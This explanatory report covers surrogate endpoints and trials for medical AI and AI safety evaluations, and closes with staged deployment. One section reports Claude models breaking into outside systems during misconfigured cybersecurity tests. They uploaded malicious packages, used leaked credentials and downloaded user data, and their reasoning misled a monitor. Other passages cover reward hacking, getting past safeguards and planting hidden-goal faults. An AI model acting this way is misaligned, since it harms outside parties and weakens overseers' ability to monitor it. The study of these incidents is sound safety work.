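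A single trial can rarely show that a surrogate meets the last condition. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* attributes this mainly to low statistical power, since a trial that finds no leftover effect of treatment may have been too small to detect one. Another difficulty is that something else may cause both the surrogate and the outcome, as heart damage may cause both extra beats and deaths. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* says this can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with good outcomes but makes the outcome worse. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for reporting trials, describes Prentice's criteria as important concepts but of limited use in practice.

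*Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) describes how researchers turned to comparing many trials instead. They plot the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the outcome, with one point for each trial, and fit a line. If treatments with larger effects on the surrogate reliably have larger effects on the outcome, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate can help predict how well it will work.

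Buyse and colleagues did this for bowel cancer. In ten trials of patients with early disease, the surrogate was the time until the cancer returned or the patient died, and the outcome was survival. They measured effects as hazard ratios, where 0.80 means that the treatment lowers the risk at any given time by 20%. The line they fitted was:

log(hazard ratio for death) = 0.02 + 0.97 × log(hazard ratio for recurrence or death)

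Treatments therefore reduced deaths by almost as much as they reduced recurrences. The two effects are similar partly because deaths count towards both measures.

Predictions from the line are uncertain, so Buyse and colleagues also calculated the surrogate threshold effect. This is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the whole 95% prediction range shows some benefit on the outcome. In early bowel cancer, this threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93, so a new drug would have to cut the risk of recurrence or death by at least 7% before doctors could expect it to prolong life.

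The result was less robust for advanced disease. Ten other trials gave a threshold of 0.86, but leaving out one trial of 150 patients lowered it to 0.77 and reduced the correlation between the two effects from 0.99 to 0.74.

In a separate set of trials, patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but a treatment's effect on shrinkage was a very poor guide to its effect on survival. Shrinkage could therefore help a doctor judge one patient's prospects, but not choose between two drugs. Similarly, even if clinicians with better-rated treatment plans had healthier patients, that would not show that AI can make patients healthier by improving the plans.

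### Benchmark gains as a surrogate

Raman and colleagues, who proposed BenchmarkCards, point out that a benchmark alone cannot show that its score tracks the real outcome. Showing this requires existing evidence of how the two are related, or a new randomised trial.

Suppose charities have run eight trials, each comparing a new version of an AI system for tenants with the previous version. For each trial, we know how much better the new version did on a benchmark and how many more tenants it helped.

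| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the benchmark, in points | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Extra good outcomes per 100 tenants | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The best-fitting line is:

extra good outcomes per 100 tenants = 0.43 × benchmark gain − 0.86

It explains 91% of the variation in benefit between the trials, which is a close fit. We can use it to predict what another new version would do:

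| Benchmark gain | Predicted extra good outcomes per 100 tenants | 95% prediction range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.4 | −1.6 to 2.5 |
| 5 points | 1.3 | −0.7 to 3.2 |
| 6.5 points | 1.9 | 0.0 to 3.8 |
| 10 points | 3.4 | 1.5 to 5.3 |

The surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain in score that predicts any gain in the outcome, is about 6.5 points. A three-point gain might be enough to top a leaderboard, but these trials give little reason to expect that it would help tenants.

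The charity also has to allow for error in the benchmark gain. If it measures a gain of eight points, give or take three, the true gain could be only five. It can be confident of a benefit only if the lower end of that range is above 6.5 points.

Measuring each benefit to within a point or two would take thousands of tenants per trial, and the calculation above treats all eight results as exact. The line is also unreliable for gains much larger than 16 points, because no trial included one.

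A more serious problem is that the relationship between score and outcome can change. Buyse and colleagues warn that their thresholds might not hold for drugs that work in a new way. Similarly, an AI developer might train a system on questions that closely resemble the benchmark and gain ten points without improving the system's advice. The line would still predict about three extra good outcomes per 100 tenants. The charity would therefore need a new trial whenever developers changed how they tried to raise the score.

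### AI Consult in Kenya

Studies of AI Consult, the tool Penda Health uses in its Kenyan clinics, have measured both surrogates and patients' outcomes. While a clinician fills in a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks it in the background. The tool shows a green light for no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Independent physicians reviewing the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care. But in follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it said they were not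 feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Korom and colleagues also estimated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Together with the percentage reductions, these figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and treatment errors in about 55%. Yet only about 4% of patients said they weren't feeling better. Most errors evidently didn't stop patients from recovering, so preventing some of them could have only a small effect on how many recovered.

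The reviewers also judged care from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records, such as missing vital signs. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the notes rather than the care. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the records, the measured reductions were larger, at 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors.

A randomised trial followed in 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Family doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

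In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the result was more common with the tool:

| Result | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating for the diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Higher rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

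If reviewers would have approved 60% of treatment plans without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 means they would approve about 72% with it. The rating clearly improved, but the trial did not find a clear change in antibiotic use, diagnoses of high blood pressure or treatment failure.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, which makes the tool look slightly harmful. But after adjusting for which clinic and clinician each patient saw, the odds ratio was 0.77, which suggests that the tool reduced failures by about a quarter.

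The likely reason for the difference is that the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, called Pipeline, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At another, Zimmerman, the numbers were 1,088 and 401. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
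| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,500 (2.2%) | 28 of 1,500 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks worse overall because most of its patients are at the clinic where failures are more common.

Something similar probably happened in the trial. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another. The adjusted figure, from the trial's primary analysis, is a better guide than the raw percentages.

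The adjusted result is still uncertain, with an interval from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and a halving lies just outside the interval. The best estimate is close to a reduction of a quarter, but the result is also compatible with no effect.

The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The control group had roughly 20 failures per 1,000, so 13 fewer would be a reduction of more than half. A benefit that large is unlikely but not impossible. By the earlier sample-size formula, a trial would need more than twice as many patients as this one to reliably detect a 25% reduction in failures. This trial therefore doesn't establish either that the tool is ineffective or that it reduces failures by 23%.

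Any benefit may be small because many illnesses in primary care clear up whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Clinicians also fully followed the advice in only about 20% of cases, though experts judged about 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. And two weeks is too short to see most of the benefit of treating a condition such as high blood pressure.

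The tool may have saved money even if it didn't improve patients' health. Antibiotic costs were about $0.15 lower per patient, while running the model cost $0.04. This comparison comes from an unplanned analysis and leaves out other costs of the software.

### When reviewers disagree

A tool's apparent benefit can also depend on who does the rating. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers saw each patient and drafted a care plan, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. The AEA RCT Registry lists the model as o1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024.

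A physician then examined and treated the same patient and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians who had never met them also rated the plans from the written notes.

| Who rated the plans | Patients | Plans with an error before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians | 59 | 63% | 16 points lower |
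| Treating physicians | The same 59 | 93% | 4 points lower (not significant) |
| Treating physicians | 450 | 64% | 1 point lower (not significant) |

The researchers chose these 59 patients because the treating physician had found serious problems in the original plan or a large difference between the two versions, so they were not typical. Even so, the academic physicians saw a clear improvement in these patients' plans, and the treating physicians did not.

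Much of the disagreement was over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more care. The academic physicians had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. But the treating physicians had met the patients and may have had good reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work.

Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. After feedback, the health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, and one was positive. That rate of about 4% was lower than the 11% found when researchers tested patients much more widely, so the model was not good at choosing whom to test. The feedback did not significantly reduce wrong treatment for malaria, urinary infections or anaemia.

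The health workers said the model helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But they were not very good at picking out its useful advice. About 53% of all the changes it recommended would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the changes they adopted.

No patient received treatment based on the health workers' plans, because the researchers considered that unethical, so the study can't show which reviewers were right about patients' health. It compares several surrogates with one another. A developer could have reported a clear success by choosing only the academic physicians' ratings.

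### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

Time saved is another tempting surrogate. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a trial covering 93,326 chest X-rays at five English hospital trusts. AI software analysed every X-ray, and staff could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, the software also flagged suspicious X-rays so that staff could report on them first.

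| Median time from X-ray to | Without AI prioritisation | With AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 73 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The wait for a report was about two of the 46 days it took to reach a diagnosis, which helps to explain why. Eliminating that wait would have saved only about 4% of the time, unless the faster report also sped up the next step.

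In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported on X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In LungIMPACT, same-day scans were rare whether prioritisation was on (88 scans) or off (84). Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests.

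LungIMPACT tested only whether changing the order of the radiologists' queue would help. The radiologists had the AI's findings on all days, so the study does not show whether AI helps them find cancer.

### What distinguished the MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, had better results. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI estimated each woman's risk, sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

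Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They also did 44% fewer readings when using AI, with little difference in false alarms.

Finding more cancers is still a surrogate, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after an apparently clear mammogram. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, but the difference was too small to show that AI was better.

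The trials differ in so many ways that any explanation for MASAI's success is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that screening programmes already recall women with suspicious mammograms for further tests, so a system was in place to act on what the AI helped to find. Patients in LungIMPACT, by contrast, moved through one queue slightly faster but then joined a slow one. The AI's task in MASAI was also closely tied to the outcome. A cancer that radiologists miss may later appear as an interval cancer, whereas many of the errors that AI Consult prevented would probably have made no difference to the patient.

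MASAI's results are also useful without evidence that patients' health improved. Radiologists are scarce, so cutting their reading work by about half without missing more cancers is valuable. A hospital with that aim can rely on what MASAI measured. A company that wants to claim its AI saves lives would need evidence on deaths, which MASAI has not provided.

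## Applying the checks to safety evaluations

Most of the problems described so far make an AI system look better than it is, and the usual result is money spent on a tool that doesn't help. In safety evaluations, the harm from an error depends much more on its direction. If a test overstates a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards, and the model refuses to answer biologists' legitimate questions. If the test understates that ability, people are left unprotected from a real danger.

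Suppose safeguards for a new model would cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are worth adding if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1%. The evaluators initially put that chance at 10%, and their test flags 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of harmless ones. If the test clears the model, the chance falls to 2.4%, so the developer should still add the safeguards. Passing a second, equally accurate test would lower it to about 0.5%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent, which is probably not true of two sets of exam questions.

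### From virology questions to laboratory work

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a set of troubleshooting questions, according to a post from METR. The virologists answered questions in their own specialties, so the comparison avoids one common weakness. But it doesn't show whether a novice with AI could do laboratory work that a novice with only the internet could not, which is what safety evaluators wanted to know.

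The nonprofit Active Site tested this with an uplift trial, a randomised trial of how much access to AI changes what people can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that together represent much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

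The trial had most of the protections that medical researchers recommend. Before it began, the team registered its main outcome, completion of all three core tasks. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The team lowered one success threshold after the trial, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI, so it could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

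Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The intermediate results looked better for AI, whose users had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. The team also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. These results are suggestive, but the team added the pooled analysis because so few people had finished. The results for the 22 steps also aren't independent, because the same people attempted them and anyone who got stuck early missed the later ones.

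Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result. They included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
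| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, but the differences between groups are uncertain because only 17 virologists took part. Their main mistake was about novices. They expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, from 30% to 40%, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

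The trial contradicts the forecast that 27% of novices with AI would succeed. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true rate for similar novices under these conditions is probably between 2% and 13%.

The trial does not contradict the forecast that AI would more than double the success rate. Going from 12% to 27% multiplies the rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. But the interval is so wide that AI might instead have cut the success rate by about three-quarters.

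The result is still some evidence against a large effect. Nine people finished, four of them with AI. If AI made no difference, the chance of exactly that split would be 25%. If AI doubled the odds of finishing, it would be about 11%. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 30%. That change is meaningful, but it wouldn't justify removing safeguards.

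The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the team expected. The team chose its sample size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the earlier formula for two proportions, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

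Safety evaluators can avoid misreading such a result by designing the study like a non-inferiority trial and setting the margin at the largest uplift they could accept without new precautions. If that margin were a doubling, this trial would not have ruled out a larger uplift.

Completing the tasks is also a surrogate for the harm people fear. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of $1 trillion of damage reduces the expected damage by $1 billion.

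The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. This fivefold uplift raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk to only 0.7%. Cancer researchers can use many trials to check whether a surrogate predicts survival, but nobody can check laboratory results against outbreaks in this way, so people have to judge how closely the two are linked.

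### Novices working at a computer

A second study of novices found a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times that of novices without AI.

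The tasks included the virology questions on which o3 had outscored most experts. Novices scored 5% on them without AI and 28% with it. Experts scored 22%; they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except AI and colleagues.

This evidence is weaker than the number of tasks suggests, because many of the answers came from the same ten people. These ten, who had no science background, did most of the question sets, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program, typically did one of the longer tasks each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work either with AI or without it.

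The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with AI averaged 25%. On one long task, novices with AI did slightly worse than those without it (53% against 58%), possibly because everyone had received the most important research paper, and AI may help less when someone already has the right source.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. This figure counts participants who gave no sign of difficulty, and some of them may never have been refused, so it doesn't show that 90% of novices could defeat a safeguard.

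The two studies are compatible because a novice at a computer can submit the model's answer without understanding it, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to carry out the advice, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they needed to see how to do things.

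### Whether laboratory trials understate the risk

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because the participants were not skilled users of AI. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. More practised users might have done better.

Some evidence counts against this. On the one task that enough people completed to allow a comparison, those who used AI more were not clearly more successful. But people may use AI more because they are stuck, which would hide any benefit of using it well.

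Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025. Even so, after learning the result, the forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those numbers may be too low, because the forecasters had just seen a disappointing result and forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI improves on benchmarks.

Experts may gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions and recognise bad advice. Models in the trial often gave novices wrong recommendations on one of the core tasks. A trained biologist might have caught many of these mistakes, but the trial provides no evidence on this. In its post, METR calls for pilot studies with experts, but notes that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new.

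Other features of the trial could have made AI look more dangerous than it is. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did the tasks separately, without ever having to combine them. In a real attempt, people would have to obtain the equipment and materials themselves and avoid detection. It is unclear whether AI's effect outside the laboratory would be larger or smaller than in the trial.

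A trial also measures an average, but the danger may come from a few unusually able and persistent people. Suppose one novice in 100 would succeed with AI and fail without it. A group of 77 has a 46% chance (0.99⁷⁷) of including no such person, while a million novices would include about 10,000.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable large numbers of novices to do this work within eight weeks, but weak evidence about experts or the models of late 2026.

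### Model organisms of misalignment

Some safety evaluations test whether a model would do harm, not only whether it could. Serious misbehaviour is rare and hard to recognise, so researchers often create it by training a model to have a particular fault, such as a hidden goal. They then study the fault or test whether their tools can find it. They call such models "model organisms", after the species that biologists use in research. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* likens the work to mouse studies, in which scientists create a disease in the laboratory to understand it.

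The great advantage of planting faults is that the researchers know the right answer, so a tool that misses one has failed. But finding planted faults is useful evidence about a tool only if natural faults are about as easy to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a fault is planted in a model affects how well tools can identify it. They gave each small language model one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with four tools that analyse a model's internal activity.

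How well the tools worked depended strongly on how the fault had been trained into the model. Researchers usually add a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Szablewski and colleagues also tried mixing the examples into an earlier stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a fault might arise naturally, and these faults were often harder to find. Faults that one model had passed on to another through its answers were usually harder still. The other methods could not be ranked consistently, because a method that made one fault easy to find could make another difficult.

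This suggests that some published successes at finding planted faults are too optimistic. However, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that training a model to have a fault can damage its other abilities, which can make results too pessimistic. In one published set of model organisms, the quality of general conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's level. A different training method largely repaired this.

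When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models with quirks about cakes, food and submarines, one detection tool, which translates a model's internal activity into likely words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. A tool could therefore fail on a model organism because training had damaged the model, yet still work on an undamaged model whose fault arose naturally.

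Wang and colleagues propose that researchers check whether a model organism reliably shows the fault, keeps its general abilities, and otherwise writes and processes text much as the original model does. They also suggest blending the trained model with the original to undo some of the damage. These checks are sensible but mostly establish face validity. To establish predictive validity, researchers would have to show that tools that do well on planted faults also do well on natural ones. That requires known natural faults, and there were some serious examples in 2026.

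### When Claude models took the internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured it, so the models could reach the internet.

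| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company | A copy of the internet, at first |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target and downloaded user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
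| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon an impossible task, could not, and then broke into someone else's machine | Part of the exercise |

When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it described them as closer to operational failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

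The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. Part of that gap must come from the method, because Anthropic asked the copies directly about realism, while the original model had to raise the question itself.

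A second experiment avoids this problem. Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, as it had without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using that route. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore doesn't explain its behaviour very well.

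People usually worry that a model that can tell when it is being tested will behave well in the test and badly in use. Here, models treated real systems as part of a test and did harm. In both cases, the developer needs to know how a model behaves when it is unsure whether its surroundings are real.

Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Running the existing tests more often would have been a poor substitute for one. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and it found three incidents involving six of those records. At that rate, 1,000 more runs would have had a 96% chance of producing no incident.

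After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation with these conditions. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem better, but their rates of severe harm in real systems are uncertain. In the simulation, they did serious harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. The software running the scenario was also set up to provoke bad behaviour.

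Anthropic had missed an earlier warning too. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task, and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers dropping the exercises a mistake. Non-inferiority trials are designed to prevent this kind of error.

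Anthropic also looked for a cause using a model organism, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained in a way that encouraged reward hacking (getting credit for a task by cheating). In a simulation based on OpenAI agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, this version carried out an attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can lead to such attacks, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

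### Medical remedies for rare, severe harms

Randomised trials can measure the steps towards a rare disaster, but not the disaster itself. They work best when a fair number of people succeed at the step they measure. A future laboratory trial could preregister intermediate progress as its main outcome, and so provide more information from the same number of people. Researchers would then have to use their judgement about how much that progress matters.

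Stricter standards of proof reduce false alarms, but they are a bad fit for safety evaluations because they make real risks easier to miss. In the Active Site trial, a significance level of 0.5% would have cut the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from 36% to roughly 10%. For severe harms, it makes more sense to ask how large an effect the data can exclude.

The advice against reporting the best of many attempts also needs changing. Evaluators testing for a dangerous ability have good reason to try many prompts and tools and look for the highest score, because a determined attacker would do the same. They can still retest the best-scoring prompt and tools on new questions to remove the part of the score that was due to luck.

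Blinding is as useful for testing safety as for testing capability. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and showed only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But for the internal research model, the monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it. Checking the actions both with and without the model's explanation is therefore safer.

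Incidents appeared only a handful of times in 141,000 records but in 82% of simulated runs, which suggests that varying the conditions is more useful than repeating the same test. Evaluators can't think of every dangerous situation, but they can turn each incident and near miss into a new test. They then need to try the model in other unfamiliar situations to check that developers haven't just trained it to pass the new test.

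Drug regulators also watch for rare harms after approval. For AI, this works only if the developer can act on what it learns. METR makes a similar point about testing after release in its post proposing regular uplift trials. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can tighten the safeguards when a trial or an incident reveals a danger, provided it has already built and tested them. But it cannot take back the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, once it has published them.

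## Moving from tests to deployment in stages

A benchmark can't show how people will respond to a system, and a large trial is a wasteful way to discover that a hospital stores its images in the wrong format. Drug developers ask the cheap questions first and pay for the next study only if the answers are good enough. Some medical researchers want the same for AI. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for models that help doctors choose heart drugs. Raman and colleagues would first test whether users' messages resemble the benchmark's, and only then pay for studies of what users do. For most systems, five stages would cover the main questions:

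| Stage | What it can show | Reason to stop | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark screening | Which systems deserve further work | The system is clearly worse than whoever does the job now | The tasks are unlike the real ones |
| Silent run on live cases | Accuracy on real inputs as they arrive | Accuracy drops and nobody can fix the cause | Nobody learns how people would use the output |
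| Small supervised trial | Whether people understand the output and catch its mistakes | Supervisors miss serious errors | Close supervision makes the system look safer than it will be |
| Pragmatic randomised trial | Whether outcomes improve under ordinary working conditions | The data show no worthwhile benefit, or can't rule out serious harm | The control group uses AI too |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms and gradual decline | Results cross a limit set in advance | Nobody has the job of acting on the data |

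*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that benchmarks belong only in the first row. It would use them to find candidates but never to justify deployment. It notes that many health AI systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients. A strict cutoff during screening would have rejected some of those useful systems. It is safer to use a benchmark to remove clearly inadequate systems than to pick the top scorer.

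### Running the system where nobody can see it

In a silent run, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but the staff never see its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to the patients.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney is due to a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent run, which is no better than guessing. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it.) The team found that the babies' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After the team corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live cases. A hospital that had skipped the silent run and gone straight to a trial would have given its doctors useless predictions.

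A silent run can also expose mistakes in how researchers chose their original cases. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running such tests at a hospital, gives the example of researchers who exclude patients using information that was not available when the model made its prediction. They might leave out everyone who turned out to have a second disease. The live system can't exclude these patients, so it has to handle harder cases than the ones in the test.

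Silent runs take time, but much less than a trial. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a children's hospital that ran a model silently for six months to predict how long heart patients would stay. The model made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions, and the team checked the results monthly. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and oversee AI, cites work by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on silent runs and wide variation in how researchers report them.

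Silent runs suit a system that takes one input and gives one output. They work less well for a chatbot, because its questions affect what the user says next. The charity from the earlier examples could silently run its system on each tenant's first message, but it couldn't learn how the tenant would have answered the system's questions.

Hiding the output also raises an ethical problem if it contains a warning that might have saved someone. Hiding the warnings is reasonable at first, because nobody knows before the run whether they are worth acting on. That reason weakens as good results accumulate, so it makes sense for someone outside the project to review the results at set times and decide whether to end the run early.

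### A small trial under supervision

In the next stage, a few people use the system while an expert checks each output before it can do harm. Researchers can see whether users understand the advice, when they override it, and whether they start to accept it without thinking. The charity could also slip in 20 letters with known mistakes and count how many its advisers catch.

A trial this small gives little evidence about benefit or rare harm. If 100 tenants use the system and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%.

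*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects statistical tests for uplift studies in general. After trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, the team concluded that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, because nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from them. This is good advice for a small trial, where a recording of one confused user may be more useful than an average, but not for the next stage, because a hospital eventually has to decide whether to buy the system.

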